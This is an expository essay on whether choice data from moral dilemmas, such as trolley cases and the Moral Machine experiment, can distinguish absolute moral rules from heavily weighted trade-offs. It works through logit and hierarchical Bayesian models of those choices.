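# Inferring Moral Rules or Weighted Trade-offs from Choices in Moral Dilemmas

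## Trolley cases, the Moral Machine and two readings of a refusal

Psychologists and philosophers often study moral judgment by describing a situation in which someone will be harmed whatever happens, and asking people which outcome they would choose. They try to infer from the answers what those people care about and how they reason. This is hard because quite different moral outlooks can lead to the same answer.

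In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers who cannot get off the track. A woman on a bridge above can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which would kill him. She refuses. Perhaps she is following a rule against killing that applies no matter how many lives killing would save. Or perhaps she has weighed the man's death against the other five and gives killing so much weight that saving five lives does not justify it, though saving fifty might.

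*Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's survey of the psychology of moral choice, covers both readings. It discusses people who hold some values "sacred" and who may regard certain acts as always wrong, whatever good would come of them. It also describes a model in which people add up all the considerations on one scale, with no special category of forbidden acts. In that model, someone who refuses to kill puts "a larger negative weight on intentionally killing" than the positive weight she puts on saving a life. If she would not kill even to save five lives, the weight on killing must be more than five times the weight on saving one.

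The footbridge case and its usual companion, the switch case, are sacrificial dilemmas, in which some people can be saved only by harming others who would otherwise be safe. In the switch case, the same trolley is heading for the same five workers, but a bystander can turn it onto a siding, where it will kill one worker. Both cases trade one life for five, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), most people think it permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to turn the trolley, while they generally condemn pushing the man. One common explanation is that pushing the man uses him as the means of saving the five, whereas turning the trolley would save them even if no one were on the siding. Philosophers have built several principles on that contrast, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than harm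 that is merely foreseen.

### Constraints, priorities and thresholds

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of the state of affairs it brings about. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only welfare, and on a simple count of welfare five deaths are worse than one in both trolley cases. But a consequentialist may count other things too. She may hold that a killing is a bad event in addition to the death it causes, and give it a large negative value when she adds up and compares the outcomes.

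A side constraint forbids a kind of act however much good it would do, instead of weighing the act's badness against its benefits. Robert Nozick made the idea prominent in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights against the claims of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates it with a case in which W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B. For Nozick, A may not kill B, even though more people will be murdered as a result. Someone who only wanted to minimise the number of murders would kill B, however bad they thought each murder was, since one murder is fewer than three. Giving killing a larger negative weight therefore does not by itself turn it into a constraint, because the weight applies to every killing, whoever commits it, while the constraint applies to what A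 does.

In a footnote, Nozick left open whether his constraints might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A critic in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that his chapter slides between "to some extent" and "entirely". The complaint is about political philosophy, but the same slide is easy to make with data, when evidence that a person gives weight to not killing is taken for the much stronger finding that nothing could outweigh it.

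Lexical priority is a third idea, similar to a constraint. It orders considerations as a dictionary orders words, so the second consideration matters only when the options tie on the first. Someone who gives human life lexical priority over animal life will save one person rather than a hundred dogs, and will consider the number of dogs only when the options are equal in human lives. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving included something close to this in its seventh rule in 2017, which gives the protection of human life top priority over that of other animals. Lexical priority differs from a side constraint when every option breaks the rule. Someone whose first concern is to kill as few people as possible can still prefer killing one to killing two, whereas a bare constraint against killing forbids both without ranking them.

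Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best results, and some deontologists accept no exceptions. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) notes that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Threshold deontologists agree that such a ban holds against ordinary benefits, but they allow exceptions when enough is at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, A may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. The threshold is the same for every wrong in a simple version of the view, but in a sliding version it rises with the gravity of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail takes far less to justify than stepping on a baby.

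Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. They also point to odd results near the line. If the people in danger fall one short of the threshold, it may become permissible to pull another person into danger, because there will then be enough lives at stake to justify killing an innocent person to save them all. A different objection matters more for inferring morality from choices. The encyclopedia entry, citing Amartya Sen (1982), suggests that the sliding version may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does herself. If so, no list of choices could distinguish the two, because they would differ only in the reasons behind the choices.

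### The Moral Machine

Most trolley experiments present a handful of stories to a few hundred people. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their collaborators launched the Moral Machine, a website to learn how the public thinks self-driving cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

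A visitor to the site sees two pictures side by side. In both, a self-driving car has lost its brakes. In one picture it stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills the other group. The visitor clicks on the outcome that he or she prefers, in answer to the question of what the car should do. Each group has between one and five members, drawn from twenty types of character:

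- a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and an elderly woman;
- a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, and a male and a female doctor;
- a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

A session has 13 scenarios. The software draws two from each of six themes (species, social status, gender, age, physical fitness and number of characters) and generates the thirteenth entirely at random. It also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the choice is between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether the crossing signal is absent, green or red. When passengers are at risk, the picture shows a concrete barrier in the car's path. A green signal means the pedestrians are crossing legally, and a red one means they are not. The themed scenarios alone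 have about 26 million possible combinations, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

This design is good at showing which features affect people's choices on average. Among the strongest average preferences were sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. The design is much less suited to telling a rule from a weight, because the two groups in the species scenarios are always the same size, such as three pets against three people. Awad and colleagues found that the public clearly agreed with Germany's rule on human and animal life, and the choices in those scenarios do fit the rule. But someone who thinks a person is worth ten dogs would make the same choices as someone who thinks no number of dogs could equal a person. Only the random scenario can set one person against several animals, and it never includes more than five.

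The number scenarios have a similar limit. The software puts the same characters on both sides and adds one to four more to one side. When the larger group stands in the car's path, the visitor faces something like the switch case, since swerving would save more lives but kill people whom the car would otherwise have missed. At the extreme, the choice is five against one. A visitor who leaves the car on course here may object to swerving into anyone at all, or may be willing to swerve only to save more than five people, a choice the site never offers. These scenarios also contain nothing like the push from the bridge, because nobody's body is used to stop the car. The website had a separate "Classic" mode with the switch and footbridge cases and a third trolley problem, but the published analysis left those answers out.

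Awad and colleagues wrote that respondents could weigh all nine features against one another or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. Their averages combined both kinds of respondent.

Participants chose to take part through a website that had spread widely online. They played as many scenarios as they liked and could leave in the middle of a session. According to the paper's supplement, there were 2.3 million respondents, of whom 492,921 filled in an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, sample sizes ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues described the sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public that might buy a self-driving car early, and they warned policymakers against treating the results as the final word. They were somewhat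 reassured that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers. That similarity is a fair reason to think the answers were not noise, but it doesn't make the sample representative of any country, and collecting millions of decisions doesn't correct for self-selection.

### Weighted sums and the logit choice rule

To infer moral values from clicks, researchers need a model of how values produce choices. The most common is the weighted utility model, which assigns a number to each feature of an outcome, adds the numbers, and predicts that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher sum.

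Suppose that every life saved counts as +1, every death the agent causes counts as −1, and pushing someone to his death counts as a further −7. Doing nothing scores 0, so acting is better than doing nothing if its score is positive. In the switch case, turning the trolley scores 5 − 1 = 4. In the footbridge case, pushing the man scores 5 − 1 − 7 = −3. Without the extra −7, both cases would score 4, and the model could not reproduce the usual pair of answers. The researcher therefore makes a claim about morality by choosing the features, before looking at any data.

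People are not perfectly consistent, so the model needs a further step that turns the difference in score into a probability. The logit choice rule is the standard formula for this. If D is the score for acting minus the score for not acting, then

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

where e is the constant 2.718. When D is zero the two options are equally good, and the formula gives a probability of one half. As D grows the probability climbs towards 1, and as D falls below zero it sinks towards 0, without ever quite reaching either. For the invented weights above, the predictions are as follows.

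| Case | Lives saved | Score for acting | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 5 | 4 | 98% |
| Footbridge | 5 | −3 | 5% |
| Footbridge | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| Footbridge | 11 | 3 | 95% |
| Footbridge | 20 | 12 | over 99.9% |

Doubling all the weights leaves the break-even point at eight lives but cuts the probability of pushing to save five from about 5% to about 0.2%. Large weights can therefore mean that a person cares a great deal, or only that she answers very consistently. The ratios between the weights determine the model's trade-offs.

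A fixed set of weights is a simplification. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that duties such as helping others and not harming them have no fixed weight, and that a person has to judge which is stronger in each situation. A weighted model can imitate some of this with extra features, such as the −7 for pushing, but the modeller has to think of each one in advance.

An analyst who knows only that the woman on the footbridge refused to push at five lives could explain her answer with the weight of −7, a weight of −70 or a flat prohibition. The choice matters when someone wants to use the result. Germany's commission did not take a clear stance on whether cars may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues told policymakers that such programming would have strong public support, but their evidence came from groups of no more than five. A planner considering a bus with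 forty passengers must go beyond that evidence, and what he should expect from the people who refused depends on why they refused. People who hold a weight will change their answer at some number of lives, and so will threshold deontologists, though their number may be very high. With the weights in the table, the woman is evenly torn at eight lives and very likely to push at eleven. If she holds a side constraint, she will refuse however many lives are at stake.

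## How a rule differs from a heavy weight in choice data

Suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine gives human life lexical priority over animal life, so that pets matter only as a tie-breaker. An analyst can reproduce all of her choices with a weighted sum by giving each human saved 6 points and each pet 1 point, then picking the side with the higher total. One human outscores five pets by 6 to 5, and two humans outscore one human and four pets by 12 to 10.

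The copy is exact because the scenario generator that Awad and colleagues describe never puts more than five characters on a side. One extra human adds 6 points and the pets on the other side can add at most 5, so the side with more humans always scores higher. When the humans tie, the choice depends on the pets, as her rule requires. Her choices fit any human weight above 5 equally well, whether it is 5.1 or a million. Most of the site's questions need a much lower weight. In species scenarios, where both sides have equal numbers, a human weight of 1.1 always reproduces her choice, and only the random scenario can require more.

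A heavy weight can reproduce a side constraint in a similar way. A visitor might think the car must never swerve, whoever is in front of it. If each death counts as −1, swerving in the site's scenarios gains at most four, when one person dies instead of five. A penalty of −5 for swerving therefore keeps the car going straight in every scenario.

Without a limit on the numbers, both weighted copies of the rule fail. If a human has a weight of 6 and a pet has a weight of 1, six pets tie with one human and seven outweigh her. Raising the human's weight to 1,000 only moves the failure to 1,001 pets. For any finite weight, some number of pets outweighs the human, but a rule-follower still saves the human.

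A utility function more flexible than a weighted sum can reproduce lexical priority for groups of any size. Suppose a group's utility is its number of humans plus p/(p + 1), where p is its number of pets. One pet then adds a half, nine pets add 0.9, and no number of pets adds as much as one human. Allowing groups of any size therefore rules out a constant exchange rate between humans and pets, but not every utility function.

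### A logit fit to someone who never breaks a rule

Analysts usually estimate weights from data instead of choosing them by hand. The standard method looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose someone faces ten scenarios with one human against one pet and saves the human every time. If w is the human's weight minus the pet's, the logit choice rule gives all ten choices together a probability of

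(1 / (1 + e^(−w)))^10.

When w is 1, this is about 4%. It rises to 62% when w is 3 and to 98% when w is 6. Every increase in w improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Statisticians call this problem "separation". A fitting program stops when the improvements become too small to register, so the value it reports depends on when it stops.

Bayesian models avoid the runaway estimate by starting from a prior, a distribution that sets out in advance which weights are plausible. A prior centred on zero penalises large weights, and the estimate settles where the penalty balances the improvement in fit. For n such choices and a normal prior with standard deviation s, the most probable weight satisfies

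w(1 + e^w) = n s².

This person never saved the pet in ten choices, but the model's prediction for her depends on s. With s = 1, w is about 1.6, and the model predicts that she would save the pet about one time in six. With s = 10, w is about 5.2, and the prediction is one time in 190.

An exchange rate computed from such estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose she answers ten more questions in which the two sides differ only by one extra pet, and she saves the extra pet each time. All twenty choices fit lexical priority. If both weights have a prior with s = 1, the most probable values are about 2.15 for a human and 0.85 for a pet, which makes a human worth about two and a half pets. The model then predicts an 89% chance that she would let one human die to save five pets.

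A weaker prior makes this worse. With s = 10, the weights rise to about 9.0 for the human and 4.3 for each pet, so the human is now worth only 2.1 pets. The predicted chance that she saves one human over three pets falls from 40% to 2%. The analyst could fix this by asking her about one human against five pets. She would save the human, and with a very weak prior the estimated exchange rate would settle near six pets per human. That estimate would reflect the largest number of pets in the questions, not a limit on how many pets she would sacrifice to save a human.

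A rule-follower who mistakenly clicks on the wrong picture once in a hundred times gets a finite weight of about 4.6, even without a prior. On questions with one human and one pet, her choices look like those of someone who trades humans against pets with a weight difference of 4.6. Their choices should differ as the number of pets grows, because the trader will save the pets more and more often, while the rule-follower should still slip about once in a hundred times.

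These problems matter for the Moral Machine because each session includes only two or three questions about humans and pets. A visitor's own answers can do little to move an estimate away from the prior, and borrowing information from other visitors, as hierarchical Bayesian models do, can introduce errors. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) fitted a Bayesian weighted model to the site's data. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that this model assumes from the start that respondents decide in a utilitarian fashion. They add that a fitted utility measures only what people prefer, whatever their reasons. The analysis will therefore assign utilities even to a visitor who obeys a rule.

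### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking

Philosophers face a more general version of the problem when they consequentialize a moral theory, which means finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one, and requires her to bring about an outcome that no other outranks. Both theories forbid lying and murder, but they disagree about why those acts are wrong.

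In 1993 James Dreier described the general method, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets what Dreier called a "lexically prior negative weight". *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives a rougher version for lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. A lexically prior weight can rank one lie as better than two, but an infinite weight cannot, because twice minus infinity is still minus infinity.

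Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore have all claimed, or come close to claiming, that every moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart. If they are right, a complete list of someone's moral verdicts could never show that she follows a rule rather than a ranking. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the claim goes too far. He makes it as easy as he can to recast a theory as consequentialist by letting "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximized. He still finds that consequentialism must satisfy three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance), and that each condition rules out some familiar kinds of moral theory.

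Agent neutrality requires one ranking for everybody. In the encyclopedia's example of a theory that doesn't fit this requirement, Abe refuses to break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one from any neutral standpoint, so under a neutral ranking Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually reply by giving each agent his own ranking, and in Abe's, breaking his own promise is worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs. Philosophers still dispute whether consequentializers need to do this. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontology has agent-neutral versions. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and others that agent-neutral value is logically consistent with constraints on what each agent does.

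The condition about dilemmas matters for the Moral Machine. If the right act is the one with the best outcome, some act is right whenever one outcome is at least as good as all the others, so a theory that sometimes condemns every available option has no consequentialist counterpart. But a visitor who thinks it wrong to choose either group's death must still click on one of them to continue, and the click is recorded as a preference. Leaving the site would not clearly show his objection either, because visitors also leave when they are bored.

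A click does not show whether the visitor thought the other option was forbidden or only slightly worse, so it carries less information than a moral verdict. Choices cannot establish that a person has a rule in mind, but they can show what kind of ranking would be needed to reproduce her choices: whether it trades one consideration against another at a constant rate, whether it treats her own acts as special, and how it ranks risky options.

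### More lives, more killings, and the way a death comes about

The obvious test is to raise the number of lives at stake. If a woman refuses to kill one person to save five, then fifty, then five thousand, each refusal raises the lowest weight on killing that could explain her answers. But however many times she refuses, a heavier weight, or a threshold just above the last number tested, could still explain her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* models a constraint that gives way at 1,000 lives by making a killing 1,000 times worse than letting someone die. Asking people for the lowest acceptable kill-save ratio has the same problem, because a fixed ratio is equivalent to a linear weight.

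How choices change with the number of lives at stake is more informative than a single refusal to act. If each life has a constant value and choices follow a logit rule, the probability of acting should rise as more lives are at stake. If it stays the same from five lives to five million, a constant value per life becomes very hard to believe, although the choices could still fit a model in which the total value levels off as the number of lives grows. The Moral Machine can't provide this evidence because swerving never saves more than four net lives.

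A different test is whether someone will commit one wrong to prevent several wrongs of the same kind. In Nozick's case, A can stop three murders only by killing B. If every killing counts as a loss of 1 for the death plus w for the wrong of killing, then killing B reduces the total loss by 2(1 + w), so no weight on killing in general can explain a refusal.

A heavier weight on A's own killings can explain why he refuses to kill one person to prevent several murders. If A counts his own killing as 10 and each killing by others as 1, he will refuse to kill to prevent three murders but agree to kill to prevent eleven. Researchers could test for such a weight by raising the number of murders or by making all the killings A's own. Suppose that unless A kills one person today, he will kill five tomorrow. Someone who wants to minimise his own killings will kill today, while someone under a side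 constraint against killing will refuse. Even then, a consequentializer can account for the refusal by letting the ranking of outcomes vary with time as well as with the agent, so that the killing A would do now counts for more than those he would do later.

The Moral Machine contains nothing like this. In its dilemmas, a car's brakes have failed, and nobody on the road is about to commit a murder that the car could prevent. Visitors also decide what a machine should do, so they never compare killing someone themselves with a killing by somebody else.

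It does contain a test of whether the way a death comes about matters when the outcomes are equal. An analyst can swap which of two groups stands in the car's path and see whether visitors lean towards letting the car go straight. If they do, they are not judging only by who dies and how many. But when outcomes are equal, a tiny penalty for swerving produces the same choices as an absolute ban, so these cases reveal little about the size of the penalty. Adding lives to one side tests its size, but the site can add at most four. The contrast between killing someone as a means and as a side effect appears only in the separate "Classic" mode.

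### Harm that is only probable

The rule that killing an innocent person is always wrong does not determine whether it is wrong to take a 1% chance of killing one. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers an absolutist might give and argues that each has problems.

Someone who follows an absolute rule against killing might refuse to run any risk of it, but almost every act carries some risk, so she could not drive a friend to the airport. She might instead apply the rule only when the death is certain, but hardly anything is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. The remaining possibility is to set a threshold probability t, below which large enough benefits can justify the act and above which nothing can.

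Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the threshold with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory lets you shoot a skier who means to kill, but never one who is innocently unaware of the danger. Suppose t is 10% and each skier, independently, has a 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2(0.06) − 0.06², or about 11.6%. It would be odd if you could shoot both with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hit them both.

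One of several absolutist replies, from Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), is to apply the threshold to each potential victim separately, so that shooting both skiers is allowed because neither faces a risk above 10%. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier could instead have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in those cities faces more than a 10% risk, so on this view he must have a city destroyed rather than shoot the brother.

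Another reply counts all the risks in a series of acts together. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials would push the total risk of punishing an innocent person far above it. The doctrine of double effect doesn't help much either. It can excuse a pilot who bombs a military target and foresees civilian deaths, but an agent may intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, and the doctrine doesn't settle how probable innocence must be to forbid the act.

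Huemer himself suggests giving up infinite weight. If certainly violating a constraint has a finite weight W, then a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. He accepts that some deontologists will find this too weak, but he sees no evidence that favours the absolute version. The encyclopedia's entry describes another option, which it credits to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and to Black (2020). Suppose the value of saving lives levels off so that it never exceeds 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never right, but an act with up to a 10% risk of killing someone can be right if it saves enough people. This is the same device as the pets whose total value never reaches that of one human, and questions about certain deaths cannot distinguish it from an absolute ban.

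Questions about risk can distinguish a rule from a heavy weight. Suppose an act is sure to save n lives and has a probability p of killing an innocent person. Someone who gives that death a finite weight of 8, values each life saved at 1, and weighs risks in proportion to their probability will act when n is greater than 8p. She needs more than four lives to accept a 50% risk, and more than two to accept 25%. Someone who tolerates no risk always refuses. Someone with a risk threshold starts refusing at the same probability whether the act would save ten people or ten thousand. If the value of lives levels off as in the encyclopedia's example, more lives justify more risk up to 10%, but no number of lives justifies a higher risk.

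The case of the skiers is a neater test. With a finite weight W, shooting one skier is worth 10 − pW and shooting both is worth 2(10 − pW), so shooting both is acceptable exactly when each shot is. A person who approves of each shot but rejects the pair is not weighing the risk in proportion to its size. Philosophers treat that combination as an objection to risk thresholds, but in a psychologist's data it would be some evidence that the person has one. It would not be proof, because people also misjudge small probabilities and may be averse to risk for other reasons.

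A very heavy weight is hard to detect even this way. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. Its designers have coded a duty to save lives that scores the first room −10,000 and the second −1,000, while a utilitarian theory scores them −1 and −2 and so prefers the first. The robot has only 1% confidence in the theory behind the duty, but that theory still determines its choice. With these scores, the utilitarian choice wins only when that confidence drops below about one in 9,000. The probability here is that a moral theory is correct, rather than that someone will die, but the arithmetic is the same. An experimenter who never tested probabilities below 1% could easily mistake a weight this large for an absolute rule.

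The Moral Machine has no questions about risk. Its designers drew icons for injury and for an unknown fate, but used them only in the mode where visitors build their own scenarios. In the mode that produced the published data, every character on the losing side dies. To study risk, psychologists have had to write new dilemmas. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, studied how moral judgments respond to both the ratio of lives and the probability of harm.

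## Weighted utility models fitted to Moral Machine choices

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, by Richard Kim and six co-authors, presents a weighted model fitted to Moral Machine data. The model first turns each outcome into a list of 24 numbers. Most of them count the survivors of each character type, so saving two elderly men puts a 2 in the place for elderly men. The rest record circumstances, such as how many of the survivors were crossing on a red light.

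Next, a matrix of zeros and ones converts the 24 numbers into counts of 18 more abstract features, such as being old, female, a doctor or non-human. An elderly woman adds one to both the "old" and "female" counts. Each outcome's utility is the weighted sum of these counts, and the logit choice rule converts the utilities into the probability of swerving.

In one of the paper's examples, the car is heading for three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light. It can swerve, but that would kill its passengers, a child and two adults. Suppose the pedestrians are two men and a woman, and the passengers are a boy, a man and a woman. The calculation below uses six features and invented weights.

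| Feature | Weight | Number saved by swerving | Number saved by staying on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Old | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Young | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Female | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Crossing on red | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Utility** | | **1.7** | **3.9** |

The difference is −2.2, which gives a 10% chance that the visitor swerves to save the pedestrians. If the boy were alone in the car, staying on course would score 1.5, and the chance of swerving would rise to 55%.

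The matrix lets the model predict choices about characters a visitor has hardly seen. A visitor who has judged one case with a male doctor and another with a female athlete has provided some evidence about female doctors. The drawback is that the model can only value a female doctor by adding up the values of her features. It also trades every feature against every other at a fixed rate, so in the example five people's red-light offences cancel out one human life.

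The paper calls these weights "moral principles". Each is a number such as −0.2, whereas in ordinary speech a moral principle might be a rule such as "never kill an innocent person". The model returns 18 finite numbers for every visitor, so no set of answers could make it return a rule that no other consideration can outweigh.

### Estimating eighteen weights from thirteen answers

A session's 13 answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model borrows information from other people. It assumes that visitors belong to a group, such as a country or a culture, and that their weights are scattered around the group's average in a normal distribution:

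w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g).

Here w_i is the list of one visitor's weights and w_g is the group's average, which the paper calls the group norm. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ_g show how much people disagree about each feature, and the other entries show which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high weight on babies also put a high weight on pregnant women, a visitor's answers about babies help estimate the weight she puts on pregnant women.

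The analyst has to supply priors for both the group average and the covariance matrix. The prior for the group average is centred on zero, so it does not lean towards a feature counting for or against anyone. For the covariance matrix, Richard Kim's team used the LKJ distribution, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, with its single parameter set to 2. This mildly favours weak correlations. With only two features, it makes a correlation of zero about five times as likely as a correlation of 0.9. LKJ covers only correlations, and the paper names no separate prior for the variances, which determine how far individuals can differ from the average.

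The model then estimates the group average, the covariance matrix and every visitor's weights together. The team illustrated this by fitting the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. This required estimating 1,782 individual weights, more than the number of answers, so each respondent's estimates depend heavily on the others' choices. The paper shows three respondents with visibly different weights, but it doesn't compare those weights with anything else these people did or believed.

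### A visitor who refuses every trade

Suppose that in some group the weight on a human minus the weight on a pet averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A new visitor follows a rule that humans always come first. Before she answers anything, the model predicts her choices from the group average, which gives about a 12% chance that she saves one pet over one human.

She then saves the human in n such questions in a row. The earlier equation for the most probable weight, with the group's average in place of zero, becomes

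(w − 2)(1 + e^w) = n.

After eight questions, her estimated weight is about 2.6, and the predicted chance that she saves the pet next time is still 7%. After a hundred questions, it is 2%. She would have to save the human about 4,900 times in a row before the predicted chance fell to one in a thousand. Under the normal distribution, extreme weights are very rare, with only about one person in 32,000 in this group having a weight above 6, so the model counts much of her consistency as luck.

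A hierarchical model can partly adjust, because it estimates the group's spread from the data. But a normal distribution is symmetrical, and the weights in a population with both traders and absolutists may not be. Suppose nine in ten visitors have weights around 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth chooses as if her weight were 12. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and spread would have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. It would imply that 17% of people would rather save the pet, when the true figure is about 2%.

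With only eight or thirteen answers per person, the data could hardly distinguish a weight of 12 from one of 5. The fitted distribution would probably be narrower than this, and the absolutists' estimates would be closer to everyone else's.

### Predicting the last five answers

To test the model, Richard Kim's team randomly selected 10,000 people who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers. They then drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 of these people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the remaining five. They treated each sample as a single group, although its members could come from any country.

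They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What carries a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character and circumstance | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 2 | Each abstract feature | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, with no link between people |
| Full model | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, linked through the group |

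Accuracy improved with sample size for the full model and benchmarks 1 and 2, but stayed flat for benchmark 3, in which other people's answers don't help. The paper attributes the gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 to the use of abstract features, the gap between benchmark 2 and the full model to individual differences, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model to the group structure. The last two comparisons don't isolate those causes, because only the full model also allows weights to be correlated.

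The test is good evidence that visitors differ from one another and that other people's answers help predict a visitor's own. But all four models are weighted sums, so the comparison can't show whether a model with rules would have done better. It would also have trouble detecting the error in the estimates for absolutists, because accuracy usually means the share of choices to which a model gave a probability above one half. For the visitor who always saves the human, the model gets the same score whether it puts her chance of saving the pet at 7% or at zero.

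### Slow answers and close calls

The team also compared the model's certainty with how long people took to decide. They sampled 1,727 respondents from the United States, who had made 22,451 judgments, and dropped any answer that took more than two minutes, since people could leave the site and return. For each remaining scenario, they measured certainty as the distance between one half and the model's probability that the person would swerve. People tended to answer faster when certainty was higher.

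*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* treats this as evidence that the model robustly represents how people resolve moral dilemmas. If people add up weights, a close call should take longer than a lopsided one. But someone who follows a rule could produce the same pattern. She answers quickly when the rule settles the matter, and the model assigns those scenarios high certainty because she always answers them the same way. She slows down when the rule doesn't apply and she has to think about age or fitness. Some scenarios, such as one with a single dog and a single child, may also be both easier to decide and quicker to take in.

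A more telling test would use only scenarios that the rule covers and make the trade-off steadily closer, for instance by adding pets to one side. A person who weighs humans against pets should take longer to decide as the two sides' totals get closer. Someone who always puts humans first should slow down only because there are more animals to look at.

### The theory of moral learning behind the model

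Two of the model's designers, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Joshua Tenenbaum, had already worked out its basic ideas in an account of how children learn morality. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) asked in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* how a child who sees a few people make a few choices learns how much weight to give the interests of people she has never met.

Their answer starts with whose welfare counts. If R_j is the welfare of person j, then the value that person i puts on an outcome is

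U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ α_ij R_j,

where the sum runs over everyone except i. The number γ_i says how much i cares about others compared with herself, and α_ij says how much she cares about j in particular. Someone with γ_i = 0 is completely selfish.

A child could not learn a separate α for every person, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build α from weights on five relationships: being kin, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours, belonging to the same wider community of cooperators, or simply being a person. A sixth weight, on the self, sets γ_i. They also add a term for personal attachments that these relationships don't explain. A learner who discovers that a man weights kin highly can then predict how he will treat a cousin the learner has never met.

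The learner infers other people's weights with a hierarchical Bayesian model much like the one for the Moral Machine, in which weights vary around a group average, except that here the weights must be positive and add up to one. Suppose a woman has a weight of 0.5 on kin and 0.1 on people in general. A relative counts for 0.6, because he is also a person, and a stranger counts for 0.1, so seven strangers with the same amount at stake outweigh him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a learner could encode the saying "Family comes first!" as a higher weight on kin than on the other principles. This woman's weights fit that description, and she might well say it, even though enough strangers can outweigh her relative.

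After inferring other people's weights, learners revise their own in two ways. In external alignment, they move their weights towards those of the people they value, as a child does with a parent. In internal alignment, they change their weights to fit their feelings about a particular person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a homophobic father who discovers that his child is gay. He loves the child more than his weights imply he should, and he may close the gap by giving less weight to group membership and more to people in general.

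The evidence for this comes from simulated societies of 20 agents, each of which had one relative and belonged to one of two groups. The agents at first favoured their kin and their own group. When a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen agent, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When agents formed attachments mainly with those they met most often, this took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, almost nothing changed. The simulations show how the proposed mechanism behaves, but the paper includes no tests of it on children or adults.

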